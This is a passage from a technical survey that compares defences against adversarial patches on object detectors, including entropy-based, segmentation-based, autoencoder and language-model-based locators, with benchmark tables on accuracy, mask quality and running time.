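For the noisy window, the sum is −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2. Gentle shading gets the same score because entropy depends on how many different values occur, not on how far apart they are. Jedi can therefore find a patch that is too smooth for LGS. In larger windows, shading tends to repeat values while noise keeps adding new ones, so noise usually scores higher, up to a maximum of 8 bits when all 256 brightness levels are equally common.

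Tarchoun and colleagues compared windows of 50 by 50 pixels and found that the mean entropy of patches was at least about 30% higher than that of natural images. They also recorded a patch's entropy during optimisation. The patch started as a uniform square, but its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and ended close to that of random noise. They attribute the high entropy to a patch's need to pack enough information into a small area to work on many different images.

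Jedi turns this into a defence in four steps:

1. Slide a window across the image and record the entropy at each position.
2. Discard every value below a threshold of $\mu+(w_1+w_2)\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in known clean images. The weight $w_1$ sets how cautious the defence is, and $w_2$ adapts the threshold to the current image.
3. Delete scattered fragments, then pass the map through an autoencoder that outputs a complete mask.
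4. Repaint the masked pixels from the edge inwards, much as Telea's method does but with different weights.

Jedi uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. The autoencoder has a single hidden layer of 100 units and is trained on masks with the positions, sizes and shapes that patches are likely to have. With so few units, it can only produce shapes similar to those in the training masks, so it tends to turn a broken cluster of high-entropy windows into a whole patch.

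In the original results, Jedi worked much better on indoor images than on outdoor ones. On CASIA, a set of indoor images of people, a patch lowered a YOLO detector's average precision from 91.5% to 39.6%, and Jedi restored it to 88.2%. On the outdoor Inria photographs, the patch lowered average precision from 53.2% to 12.2%, and Jedi restored it only to 28.0%. Leaves, crowds and city streets have high entropy, as patches do, so the threshold separates them poorly from a patch.

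The masks show the same problem. Jedi's mask matched the true patch with an IoU above 0.5 for 93.5% of patches on CASIA, but for only 38.8% of naturalistic patches on Inria, where LGS reached 73.1%. The 90% average in the Jedi paper's abstract matches the three other tests in its table and leaves out the Inria result. The threshold also depends on having clean images from the right kind of scene. Jing and colleagues found the default settings less effective on their data and had to tune them for some patches.

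*SpaNN* (2025) describes a version of Jedi that runs a classifier on both the original and the repaired image and reports an attack if the two labels differ.

### A patch that does not match its surroundings

PAD, Jing and colleagues' method, needs no example patches and no statistics from clean images. It combines two cues. A patch comes from outside the scene, so its content should have little to do with the pixels next to it. It may also have been compressed differently from the rest of the image.

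For the first cue, PAD calculates the mutual information between each window $A$ and each of the four windows next to it, $B$:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the pixel values in one window reduces uncertainty about those in the other. Neighbouring pieces of sky or wall should share information, and a patch should share little with the wall behind it. But the paper's formula for the heat map averages the four values directly, so the windows that share the most information get the most heat, when by the stated idea they should get the least.

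The formula may work anyway because estimates from small windows can be high for noise even when the windows are independent. For example, if two unrelated noisy windows of four pixels are paired pixel by pixel, every pair of values occurs exactly once, so the estimate is log₂[¼ / (¼ × ¼)] = 2 bits, the highest possible. Two flat windows give 0. If this happens in PAD, its first cue responds to busy texture, much as Jedi's does. Anyone reimplementing PAD should check the direction of the map against the published code.

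The second cue comes from JPEG compression, which splits an image into frequency components and rounds each one to a multiple of some step. With a step of 10, a component of 37 becomes 40. Compressing it again with the same step leaves it at 40, but a step of 7 changes it to 42. A region therefore changes least when it is recompressed at a setting close to its earlier one. PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings and records the squared change at each pixel. If the patch and the scene were previously compressed differently, some settings change one much more than the other.

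The rest of the procedure turns the two maps into a mask:

1. Rescale both maps to run from 0 to 255 and average them.
2. Set the lowest 80% of the values to zero.
3. Remove isolated dots and thin bridges, and close small gaps, by shrinking and expanding the remaining areas.
4. Run Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines every distinct region in a picture, and keep each region that the map covers by at least half.
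5. Fill those regions with black.

Step 2 keeps the fifth of the map with the highest values even when the image contains no patch. The next two steps must then discard these areas, which works as long as they are scattered. It worked on the Inria photographs, where clean AP50 for Faster R-CNN was 96.1% both with and without PAD.

On attacked photographs, PAD raised the same detector's AP50 from 50.4% to 84.6% against a patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues, and from 47.7% to 83.2% against one naturalistic patch. Its weakest result was on YOLOv5s, where it raised AP50 only from 36.0% to 42.0% against another naturalistic patch.

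These were digital tests, which favour the compression cue because they involve pasting a patch with its own compression history into a finished photograph. With a printed patch, one camera captures and compresses the patch and the scene together. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the compression cue, and they expect mutual information to matter more. They also printed nine patches and filmed people holding them in five places. On 1,100 frames, which they selected because the attacks worked comparatively well there, YOLOv8n had a better precision-recall curve with PAD than with Jedi.

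### Networks trained to recognise patches

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, let a network learn the cue from examples. Their defence, SAC, uses a U-Net, a type of network that gives every pixel a probability of belonging to some category, here "patch". They first trained it on 55,000 attacked images. An attacker can target this network as well as the detector, so they then hardened it with adversarial training of its own:

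$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,l}\Big[\lambda\,L\big(s_\theta(x),0\big)+(1-\lambda)\max_{P}L\big(s_\theta(A(x,l,P)),M\big)\Big]$$

$s_\theta$ is the segmenter, and $A$ pastes patch $P$ into image $x$ at a random location $l$. $M$ is the true mask, and the loss $L$ penalises every pixel that the segmenter gets wrong. The first term uses clean images, where the correct mask is empty, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. The inner maximum is a 200-step PGD search for the patch that the segmenter marks worst. The trainer chose the location, so the correct mask is known without labelling. This stage needs fairly little computation because it does not use the detector. One pass through the COCO training images took about eight hours on ten graphics cards.

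The segmenter's mask may still have holes. SAC completes it by assuming that the patch is a square with one of a few possible sizes. It keeps every such square in the image that differs from the segmenter's mask in at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the square's area. The final mask is the union of these squares.

For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and a $\gamma$ of 0.3, the limit is 3,000 pixels. If the segmenter misses 2,000 patch pixels and wrongly marks 500 outside the patch, its mask differs from the true one in 2,500 pixels. This is within the limit, so the true square is among those SAC keeps, and the final mask must cover the whole patch. The guarantee holds only when the segmenter's error is within the limit and the patch's true shape and size are on the list.

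A high $\gamma$ also makes the mask too large. If the segmenter marks the patch perfectly, a square shifted sideways by 15 pixels differs in only 15 × 100 × 2 = 3,000 pixels, so SAC would keep it too. The final mask would extend up to 15 pixels beyond the patch on every side and cover about 60% more area. To limit this, SAC starts with a low $\gamma$ and raises it only if no square qualifies. If none qualifies even at the highest value, it treats the image as having no patch. For patches that may not be square, it adds the segmenter's own mask to the result. It then fills the mask with black.

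On COCO, a 100-by-100-pixel patch cut Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 49.0% to 14.4%. SAC restored it to 45.0% and left AP50 on clean images unchanged. When the attacker also targeted the defence, AP50 was 18.7% with the basic segmenter. Adversarial training of the segmenter raised it to 40.5%, and adding shape completion raised it to 44.0%.

All of SAC's training patches were noise, and it often fails to recognise anything else. Jing and colleagues measured how many patches each defence found on the Inria photographs, counting a patch as found if the mask covered at least half of it. The figures are percentages:

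| Patch | SAC | Jedi | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 100 × 100 pixels | 100.0 | 40.6 | 100.0 |
| Printable patch (Thys and colleagues' method) | 33.7 | 28.9 | 85.9 |
| Naturalistic patch P1 | 1.3 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| Naturalistic patch P2 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Naturalistic patch P4 | 29.7 | 34.8 | 81.5 |

SAC found only a third of the printable patches but still raised AP50 from 50.4% to 80.7%. The attack puts a patch on almost every visible person, including tiny figures in the distance. Many of the patches SAC missed may be these small ones, which would have little effect on the score.

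NAPGuard directly targets naturalistic patches. Zheng and colleagues describe it as an object detector that draws boxes around patches. In training, it aligns what its designers call "aggressive" features. At run time, it suppresses natural-looking features, which might otherwise disguise a patch that shows a dog. Its masks are always rectangular because it draws boxes. Zheng and colleagues attribute its weaker results on irregular shapes to this and to training only on rectangular patches. With NAPGuard in place, AP50 was 78.5% against a square patch and 74.1% against a dog-shaped one. But it was only 52.2% against AdvCloak, which is rectangular, so shape can't be the whole explanation.

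### An extra class in the detector

*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) builds the locator into the detector. When trained on PASCAL VOC, YOLOv2 outputs 25 numbers for each candidate box, the last 20 of which are class scores. Adversarial YOLO (Ad-YOLO) adds a 26th, the score for the class "patch", and leaves the rest of the network's structure unchanged. The detector learns to report the person and the patch as two overlapping objects, so the method uses no mask or fill.

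The training patches have to be varied, so Ji and colleagues collected them over several rounds. They attacked YOLOv2 from five starting points, retrained it on images with the resulting patches, and attacked it again. In total, they attacked four versions of the detector five times each and took ten snapshots from each attack, which gave 200 patches. They used 160 of these for training.

They then optimised new patches against both detectors. On the Inria test photographs, average precision for people fell from 88.1% to 33.9% with ordinary YOLOv2, and from 86.9% to 80.3% with Ad-YOLO. In Li and colleagues' adaptive tests on Faster R-CNN, the patch class barely helped, so Ad-YOLO's 80.3% may depend on the detector and the attack.

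The patch class also does little against an appearing attack in which a patch imitates a person and makes detectors report one. Zheng and colleagues turned Ad-YOLO's patch boxes into masks and used them to defend six detectors against such a patch. On five of the six, the false detections scored slightly higher than with no defence. They attribute this to Ad-YOLO's ability to recognise people, which leads it to label the patch "person" too.

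### Patch types missing from the training set

Training a locator on more varied patches can make it much more effective against an attack missing from its training data. Zheng and colleagues retrained three of these locators on patches from many attacks and detectors, but held out AdvCloak for testing. AP50 against AdvCloak rose from 4.2% to 71.3% with SAC and from 52.2% to 73.2% with NAPGuard, but only from 18.3% to 22.4% with Ad-YOLO.

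Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested the same weakness more systematically, on a simpler task. Their defence only detects whether an image contains a patch, without locating or removing it. A pretrained network converts the image into a list of features, and a conventional classifier such as AdaBoost or logistic regression uses them to label the image "clean" or "patch". They trained the classifier on clean images and images with one kind of patch, and tested it on that kind and nine others.

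On the patch used in training, the best combination classified 99.3% of COCO images and 99.0% of ImageNet images correctly. On the nine other patches, the best average accuracy was 79.9% for COCO and 76.9% for ImageNet. Guessing would give 50% if clean and attacked images were equally common, so the classifier had learned something general about patches, but it still got at least one image in five wrong. Adding ordinary image noise lowered accuracy by another five to six percentage points.

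The best design also depended on whether the patches were familiar. VGG16 features with AdaBoost worked best on familiar patches, but AdaBoost was among the classifiers whose performance dropped most on unfamiliar ones. A vision transformer with a linear classifier worked best on those. A defender who compares locators only on the patches used for training may therefore choose the wrong one, and should also test them on patch types kept out of training.

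### Models of what a clean image looks like

A network that learns only from clean images, such as NutNet, needs no examples of patches. Zheng and colleagues describe NutNet as an autoencoder trained so that it can rebuild only content from a particular set of clean images. It splits the image into blocks and rebuilds each one. If a rebuilt block differs too much from the original, the defence masks the block and fills it with mid-grey.

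Suppose four pixels of a clean block have values of 100, 110, 120 and 130, and the network returns 102, 109, 119 and 131. The mean squared error is 1.75. If a patch changes those pixels to 12, 230, 97 and 145, and the network returns 95, 140, 118 and 125, the error is about 3,960. Any threshold between the two errors would separate the clean block from the patched one.

This depends on the network rebuilding patches badly. An autoencoder that has learned edges and textures in general may rebuild a patch quite well, and the error would then be too small to notice. NutNet's "destructive training" is meant to prevent this by limiting what the network can rebuild. Mistaking harmless background for a patch is harder to avoid, because unusual background also falls outside what the network has learned. Zheng and colleagues found that NutNet tends to make this mistake. However, it needs no assumptions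 about the patch itself, and AP50 with NutNet was 81.9% against their square patch and 82.8% against their dog-shaped one.

DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step and can be steered by a text prompt. It uses one tuned prompt to locate the patch and another to restore what should be there. In the same two tests, AP50 was 57.4% and 67.3%. Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of DIFFender because the published code was incomplete, so the original may do better. DIFFender could be weakest at locating patches made by a diffusion model. One attack in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark optimises a picture of a Pomeranian inside Stable Diffusion, and a similar model may not detect anything unusual in the result.

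Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, trained one network to both locate and repaint the patch, using attacked images and their clean originals. An encoder converts the image into features, which go to three decoders. The first predicts the patch's outline from the mismatch between the patch and its immediate surroundings. The second predicts the region the patch covers from the unusually large values that a patch produces deep inside a network. The third repaints that region.

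Before repainting, the network adjusts the values in the masked region to resemble those in a ring around it:

$$v'=\frac{v-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}\,\sigma_n+\mu_n$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation in the masked region with a margin, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are those of the ring. If the region has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 40, and the ring has 90 and 10, a value of 190 becomes (190 − 150) / 40 × 10 + 90 = 100. The decoder then adds detail. Its training loss compares the repaired image with the original pixel by pixel. It also compares the features that another network extracts from each, so a repair that looks right but still carries the attack would have a high loss.

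Training the encoder, locator and painter together did not work well, apparently because the locator pushes the features towards yes-or-no values while the painter needs detail. Chen and Wei instead trained the locator with a temporary encoder, and used the locator's masks to train the main encoder and the painter. They then froze the main encoder, adapted the locator to it, and retrained the painter on the adapted locator's masks.

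With YOLOv4 on Chinese traffic signs, three attacks cut mean average precision from 0.89 to 0.18–0.25, and the defence raised it to 0.44–0.51. These figures are rough because the test had only 50 images. The defence uses a patch's outline as one of its two cues, so it does much worse on patches with smoother edges or shapes that differ from those in training.

Repainting helped considerably here. On cropped traffic signs, a classifier was right on 92.9% of attacked images with the full method, but on 73.9% when Chen and Wei filled the located area with black instead. Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and inpainted fills across nine defences for detecting people, and found that the fill made little difference overall. The results may differ because a person with a black square on the chest still has a visible head and legs, while a speed-limit sign without its digits could be any of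 several signs. An inpainting model trained on the same few dozen signs can often restore the missing content, though it could also paint the wrong number.

### Missed patches and masked objects

Every locator can miss a patch or mask something innocent, and the two errors affect a detector's boxes differently.

If the defence misses a patch, the attack stays in place. After a hiding attack the person still has no box, which lowers recall, and after an appearing attack the false box remains, which lowers precision. Liu and colleagues point out that a patch can also disturb predictions for objects elsewhere in the image, because detectors use the surroundings to interpret each object. A missed patch may therefore make the detector miss people who aren't carrying one.

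The harm from masking a region that contains no patch depends on where the region is. A black square on an empty wall usually changes nothing. If the mask covers a whole person, that person's box disappears, just as in a successful hiding attack. If it covers part of a person, the detector may draw a smaller box around what is left. For a person 160 pixels tall, a mask over the lowest 60 pixels could leave a box 100 pixels tall, with an IoU of 100 / 160 = 0.63, which still counts as correct for AP50. A mask over the lowest 90 pixels would leave an IoU of 0.44, and AP50 would count the error twice, as a false box and as a missed person. Liu and colleagues suggest training the detector further on images with random black blocks, so that it works better on masked images.

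In bad cases, detection is worse with the defence than under the attack alone. In Chen and Wei's traffic sign test, one attack left YOLOv4 with a mean average precision of 0.18, and adding LGS lowered it to 0.07.

Most of these methods have a setting that trades one error for the other. In LGS, raising the smoothing factor $\lambda$ from 1.5 to 2.3 increased Inception v3's accuracy from 55.7% to 69.4% on images with a patch over 4% of their area, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 72.7% to 71.1%. Jedi's weight $w_1$ and PAD's 80% cut-off have the same role. The best setting depends on how much ordinary clutter a camera sees, so a defender has to tune it on both attacked images and clean footage from that camera.

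Comparing the detector's output before and after the repair, as the alarm in *SpaNN* does for a classifier, can help an operator judge which error has occurred. A box that appears only after masking suggests that the mask removed a hiding attack. If a box disappears, the defence may have removed a false object or covered a real one.

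## Purification defences compared on one benchmark: robustness, clean accuracy and running time

The scores in the original papers cannot be used to rank the purifiers, because each group chose its own patches, detectors and images. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences, none of them their own, under the same conditions. Nine find suspected patches and mask or repaint them. The other two are certified defences, which Zheng and colleagues tested separately.

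### Test conditions

The benchmark uses 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Eight of the attacks have one patch for each detector, 88 in total, and the other five have six between them. Each of the 94 patches was added to 1,000 images, which gives 94,000 patched images.

The photographs come from the Inria Person and COCO datasets and are resized or padded to 416 by 416 pixels. In the hiding tests, every labelled person wears the patch. In the appearing tests, the patch measures 30 to 80 pixels and is placed at random in a picture without people. The scores cover only the detection of people.

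In the main test, the attacker has full access to the detector but does not know about the defence. Zheng and colleagues adjusted some methods to make the comparison fairer, so the LGS scores are for the version with a solid fill.

The defences were not all trained on the same data. SAC was tested with its published weights, and NAPGuard was trained on an earlier collection of 9,266 images with 25 kinds of patch. The results for these two methods therefore reflect the combined effect of their design and training data.

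### Scores and running times

The table gives AP50 for people, in per cent. "Average" is the mean over the 11 detectors, and "lowest" is the score for the worst combination of patch and detector. Zmask, the only new purifier here, searches for unusually strong activations inside a network.

| Defence | Hiding attack, average | Hiding attack, lowest | Clean images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
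| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.46 s |
| LGS, solid fill | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.83 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12 s |

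Even the weakest purifier nearly doubles the undefended score, but the best is still 16 points below the clean score. The top three are within 0.6 points of one another, and their order depends on the detector. NAPGuard has the highest average on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two.

Two of the purifiers lower YOLOv7's score under attack, from 65.14% with no defence to 63.66% with NutNet and 56.53% with DIFFender, while NAPGuard raises it to 77.74%. YOLOv7 resists these patches better than the other detectors do, so a purifier has less damage to repair and its errors are more likely to outweigh its benefit. On clean images, NutNet lowers YOLOv7's AP50 from 95.58% to 87.20%.

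Clean accuracy matters more than the small gaps in accuracy under attack at the top of the table. NutNet scores 0.59 points higher than NAPGuard under attack but 3.27 points lower on clean images. If a share $q$ of the images contain a patch, NutNet has the higher overall average only when $0.59q>3.27(1-q)$. This requires $q$ to be above about 85%, and few cameras will ever record that high a share of patched images. A better argument for NutNet is that its worst-case score is nine points higher than NAPGuard's. It also had the lowest attack success rate of all the purifiers.

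Some methods are too slow for live video. A camera that records 25 frames per second leaves 40 milliseconds for each frame. SAC comes close to that, while NutNet could handle about 14 frames per second and NAPGuard about two. PAD would need 33 days to process one hour of video, so it suits only single images or short clips.

The main results evidently leave out AdvCloak, a patch optimised to survive bending and stretching. SAC scored only about 4% against it, compared with a lowest score of 20.62% in the table. NutNet scored 64.14% against AdvCloak and PAD 59.04%. Of the other purifiers, only NAPGuard exceeded 43%.

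When the appearing attack imitates a person, a lower AP50 is better, because the detections scored as correct are false "person" detections on the patch. YOLOv2 scored 35.43% with no defence. PAD and NutNet reduced this to zero, as they did on the five other detectors tested. NAPGuard reduced it to 1.04%, while SAC only halved it.

Several defences made this attack more effective, although the paper describes Ad-YOLO as the only one that did. In the paper's own figures for the detector SSD, the score rose from 2.99% without a defence to 12.58% with DIFFender, 12.01% with Zmask and 7.01% with SAC.

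### Accurate masks and good detection

Zheng and colleagues advise against judging a purifier by its masks, based mainly on results for two methods. NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other method, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate despite only average accuracy in locating patches.

The next table compares AP50 with mask accuracy for five attacks. T-SEA and AdvPatch are noisy-looking patches, and TC-EGA is the repeating pattern of Hu and colleagues, used here as a patch. GNAP and DM-NAP are naturalistic patches that show dogs. Mask accuracy is the IoU between the mask and the true patch, computed over the pooled pixels of all images. All figures are percentages. The undefended scores seem too high to be averages over all 11 detectors, so they are best compared with one another, not with the main results.

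| Attack | AP50, no defence | AP50, PAD | AP50, NAPGuard | AP50, NutNet | Mask, PAD | Mask, NAPGuard | Mask, NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 23.9 | 77.2 | 18.1 |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 21.4 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 | 21.4 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 25.5 | 10.6 | 38.9 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 18.6 | 35.0 | 13.0 |

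Against DM-NAP, NAPGuard's masks were almost three times as accurate as NutNet's when measured by IoU, but its AP50 was seven points lower. IoU penalises all wrong pixels equally, even though a black square on empty pavement does not harm detection. Masking only part of a patch may also be enough to break up its pattern.

A defence's IoU also depends on whether it is averaged over images or calculated from the pooled pixels of all images. Suppose a defence finds 9,000 of the 10,000 pixels of a large patch in one image and 10 of the 100 pixels of a small patch in another, and marks nothing else. The IoUs are 0.9 and 0.1, so their mean is 0.5. Pooling the pixels gives 9,010 / 10,100, or 0.89, because most of the pixels belong to the large patch. SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet score higher with pooling than with the mean. The other methods, including PAD, score lower with pooling, which Zheng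 and colleagues attribute to large areas of background in these methods' masks.

Larger patches were easier to locate, but AP50 after the defence was lower for them, probably because a larger patch hides more of the person and masking cannot restore the hidden part.

### How much of the picture a purifier destroys

Clean AP50 can stay high even when a purifier blacks out much of the picture. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which PAD, Jedi and NutNet removed faces and shop windows while the detector still found the pedestrians. Jing also led the work on PAD, so this is partly a criticism of the group's own method.

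They propose several measures, four of which matter most here:

- The false-positive pixel ratio is the share of all masked pixels that lie outside the true patches. Dividing by the size of the mask, and not by the size of the image, keeps large images from hiding the error.
- The false-positive image ratio is the share of images with a noticeable error, meaning that the wrongly masked pixels exceed a tenth of the correctly masked ones.
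- Patch recall is the share of patches of which the mask covers at least half.
- Mean IoU compares the whole mask with the true patches in each image and averages over the images.

Suppose a patch has 2,000 pixels and the mask has 3,000, of which 1,500 fall on the patch. The other 1,500 mask pixels are wrong, so the pixel ratio is 50%, and the image counts as having a noticeable error because the number of wrong pixels is above the threshold of 150. The mask covers 75% of the patch, so the patch counts as found, and the defence would count as a success if judged by recall alone. The IoU is 1,500 / 3,500, or 0.43.

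Jing and colleagues applied the measures to Inria photographs. These are the results for a patch with a flower pattern, in per cent:

| Defence | Masked pixels outside the patch | Images with a noticeable error | Patches found | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3.44 | 5.90 | 4.11 | 3.26 |
| Jedi | 80.06 | 14.58 | 5.19 | 1.64 |
| PAD | 61.53 | 87.50 | 55.19 | 27.89 |
| NutNet | 63.61 | 99.65 | 85.42 | 37.74 |
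| SATED | 1.35 | 1.04 | 84.82 | 83.77 |

SAC makes few errors because it masks very little. NutNet finds most of the patches, but in almost every image it also masks an area that isn't a patch. Its recall depends heavily on the patch's pattern and was only 7.72% against a naturalistic patch labelled P1.

The same pattern of errors appeared with noise patches on street scenes. All five methods found every patch, but between 58% and 81% of the pixels masked by Jedi, PAD and NutNet were outside the patches, compared with 10% for SAC.

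This matters less if the system runs the detector on the repaired copy and stores the original frame, because the operator then loses no faces. The repair still affects a detector that looks for several kinds of object. Both studies mainly score how well people are detected, so a mask over a bicycle or a road sign leaves their scores unchanged even though a self-driving car would miss the object.

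### A defence that asks whether an object belongs

SATED is the defence that Jing and colleagues propose. They argue that most wrong masks come from a lack of understanding of the scene, since a shop window can have the same statistics as a patch. SATED therefore uses a multimodal language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. It needs no training on patches and works as follows:

1. The prompt describes a patch in words. It covers a limited area, its purpose is to mislead a vision system, and its content and style do not fit the scene.
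2. The language model scans the picture for candidates.
3. For each candidate, the prompt asks how the content relates to its surroundings. If there is a connection, the model reconsiders whether the region is a patch.
4. The model outputs a box and a point for each remaining patch, an explanation, and an instruction for repainting.
5. A newer version of Segment Anything turns the boxes and points into an exact mask.
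6. An image generator repaints the masked area according to the instruction.

The third step reduces masking errors, lowering the share of masked pixels outside the patch from 6.73% to 2.51% in one test.

Jing and colleagues tested the whole defence on 11 patches with Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8n and DETR. With it, AP50 was at least 88.1% in every case, while with PAD it ranged from 70.7% to 95.0%. AP50 on clean images changed by half a percentage point or less.

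On the APRICOT photographs, SATED lowered the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.25%, and a version of SAC trained for the purpose lowered it to 2.17%. Because the undefended rate was already low, this test is weak evidence of how well either defence works against strong printed attacks.

Jing and colleagues report that their own adaptive attack had almost no effect on SATED. An independent test would be more convincing, because the designers of a defence have little incentive to find the attack that breaks it. SATED's running time is probably closer to DIFFender's 12 seconds than to NutNet's 0.07, because every image passes through a language model, a segmenter and an image generator.

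In the same experiments, NutNet lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 below the undefended score for 8 of the 11 patches, and DETR's for 10 of the 11, although it had the highest average in the benchmark tests by Zheng and colleagues. Different image sizes or thresholds may explain the discrepancy.

Recall varies just as much between tests. For a patch labelled P1, Jedi's recall was 0.27% and PAD's was 70.97%. The original PAD paper reported 27.3% and 31.2% for a patch with the same label. Defenders should use published rankings only to shortlist defences, then repeat the test on footage from their own camera.

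### Why naturalistic patches get through

Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in noisy and naturalistic patches and found little difference in the high ones, which carry fine detail. This is at odds with a common explanation for the success of naturalistic patches, that they have only as much fine detail as their surroundings while noisy patches have a lot.

They propose instead that naturalistic patches lie far from the patches that a defence has learned to recognise. To measure this they used the Fréchet Inception Distance. A network trained to recognise objects turns each set of pictures into features, and the distance compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

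$$d^2=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

For patches made on Faster R-CNN, the distances among T-SEA, AdvPatch and TC-EGA were 57 to 75, while the two naturalistic patches were 149 to 173 away from those three. A locator trained on noisy patches would therefore have seen nothing like the naturalistic ones. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which introduced DM-NAP, had already suggested this as the reason SAC missed DM-NAP patches.

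For the TC-EGA pattern made on YOLOv2, distance from the training patches predicted NAPGuard's failure better than natural appearance did. The pattern does not look natural, but its distances from the AdvPatch and T-SEA patches for that detector were 142 and 163. NAPGuard's AP50 on YOLOv2 was 47.48% against TC-EGA, compared with 72.87% against T-SEA.

The explanation is less convincing for defences that learn only from clean images. On Faster R-CNN, the naturalistic patches were further from clean images than the noisy ones were (156 and 159, compared with 91 to 127), so NutNet should find them more easily. Its masks were fairly accurate for GNAP but least accurate for DM-NAP.

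Naturalistic patches also do less damage, because making a patch look natural weakens the attack. With no defence, AP50 was 73.5% under GNAP and 71.2% under DM-NAP, compared with 34 to 44% under the other three attacks. The detector may therefore score higher when a defence misses a naturalistic patch than when it catches most of a stronger one.

### Retraining on more varied patches

If distance from the training data is the problem, more varied training patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three locators and tested them on seven attacks. AP50 rose by 15.09 points on average, but much of this came from SAC's large gain against AdvCloak, and the median gain was eight points.

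The training set included patches of the same kind as those in five of the attacks. It lacked AdvCloak and AdvTshirt (a patch optimised for a wrinkling shirt), so these two attacks are stricter tests. Against AdvTshirt, AP50 rose from 34.27% to 64.47% with SAC, from 8.19% to 37.53% with Ad-YOLO, and from 50.21% to 70.89% with NAPGuard.

The choice of dataset matters as much as the decision to retrain. SAC reached only 45.06% against AdvTshirt after training on the 9,266-image collection that NAPGuard normally uses. Training NAPGuard on APRICOT, which has 1,011 photographs of real printed patches, lowered its score from 50.21% to 41.27%. Realistic photographs evidently do not make up for a small dataset with few kinds of attack. The clean scores in the main table are for the original versions, so anyone who retrains a locator has to measure its clean accuracy again.

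### Black fill or inpainting

Zheng and colleagues compared fills and found that black worked better than grey, and that inpainting helped some defences and harmed others, but the differences were small. They conclude that the fill doesn't need to restore the image exactly, because it only has to remove the patch's influence on the detector.

Jing and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They kept SATED's masks and changed only the fill, which gave these AP50 scores for YOLOv8n:

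| Fill | Objectness patch | P1 | P2 | P3 | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 77.2 |
| Navier–Stokes inpainting | 88.8 | 79.6 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 76.5 |
| Image generator | 91.4 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 80.8 |

The traditional Navier–Stokes method extends lines of equal brightness into the hole. It does better than a black fill on two patches and worse on three, a mixed result like those in the benchmark. Only the image generator does better than a black fill on every patch, by 1.5 to 13.3 points.

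Differences in mask quality may explain the disagreement. Most of the benchmark's masks were poor, and a better fill cannot restore the detection when the mask misses the patch or covers half the person. SATED's masks are accurate, so the fill is the main remaining source of error. The generator also re-encodes the whole image, which may weaken traces of the patch that the mask missed.

Filling the masked area with black is the sensible default for person detection with an ordinary patch locator, because it takes almost no time. A slow generative inpainting model is worth testing only once the locator's masks are accurate.

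### Printed patches and larger images

Zheng and colleagues took 540 frames with a phone to test 30 printed patches. They varied the distance (3, 6 and 9 metres), the brightness (five levels) and the viewing angle (−90 to 90 degrees). Eighteen frames per patch are too few to compare individual patches under each condition.

As distance increased, the attacks weakened and the undefended detector's AP rose from about 60% to 85%. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with AP 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light helped the defences. A tester who photographs patches mostly from the side or from far away will therefore overestimate a defence.

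LGS and NAPGuard removed printed patches in several settings. PAD lost its lead to many other methods because it mistook people for patches. Its compression cue is weaker on printed patches, which could contribute to the errors.

The benchmark's small images are another limitation. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution driving images, in which pedestrians are often small. NAPGuard's AP50 for detecting patches was 99.46% on Inria but between 42.92% and 58.15% on four high-resolution datasets, because it missed patches or drew boxes that were too small.

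PAD often found only a fragment of the patch in these images and masked buildings behind the pedestrians. On two of the four datasets, PAD raised the attack's success rate, from 38.37% to 50.68% and from 43.12% to 48.40%. High scores on 416-pixel images are therefore weak evidence that a purifier will protect a car's object detector.

### Adaptive attacks and certified defences

All the results so far assume an attacker who does not know about the purifier. Zheng and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on each one. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they used the adaptive attacks from the original papers. They designed the rest themselves:

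| Defence | What the adaptive attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
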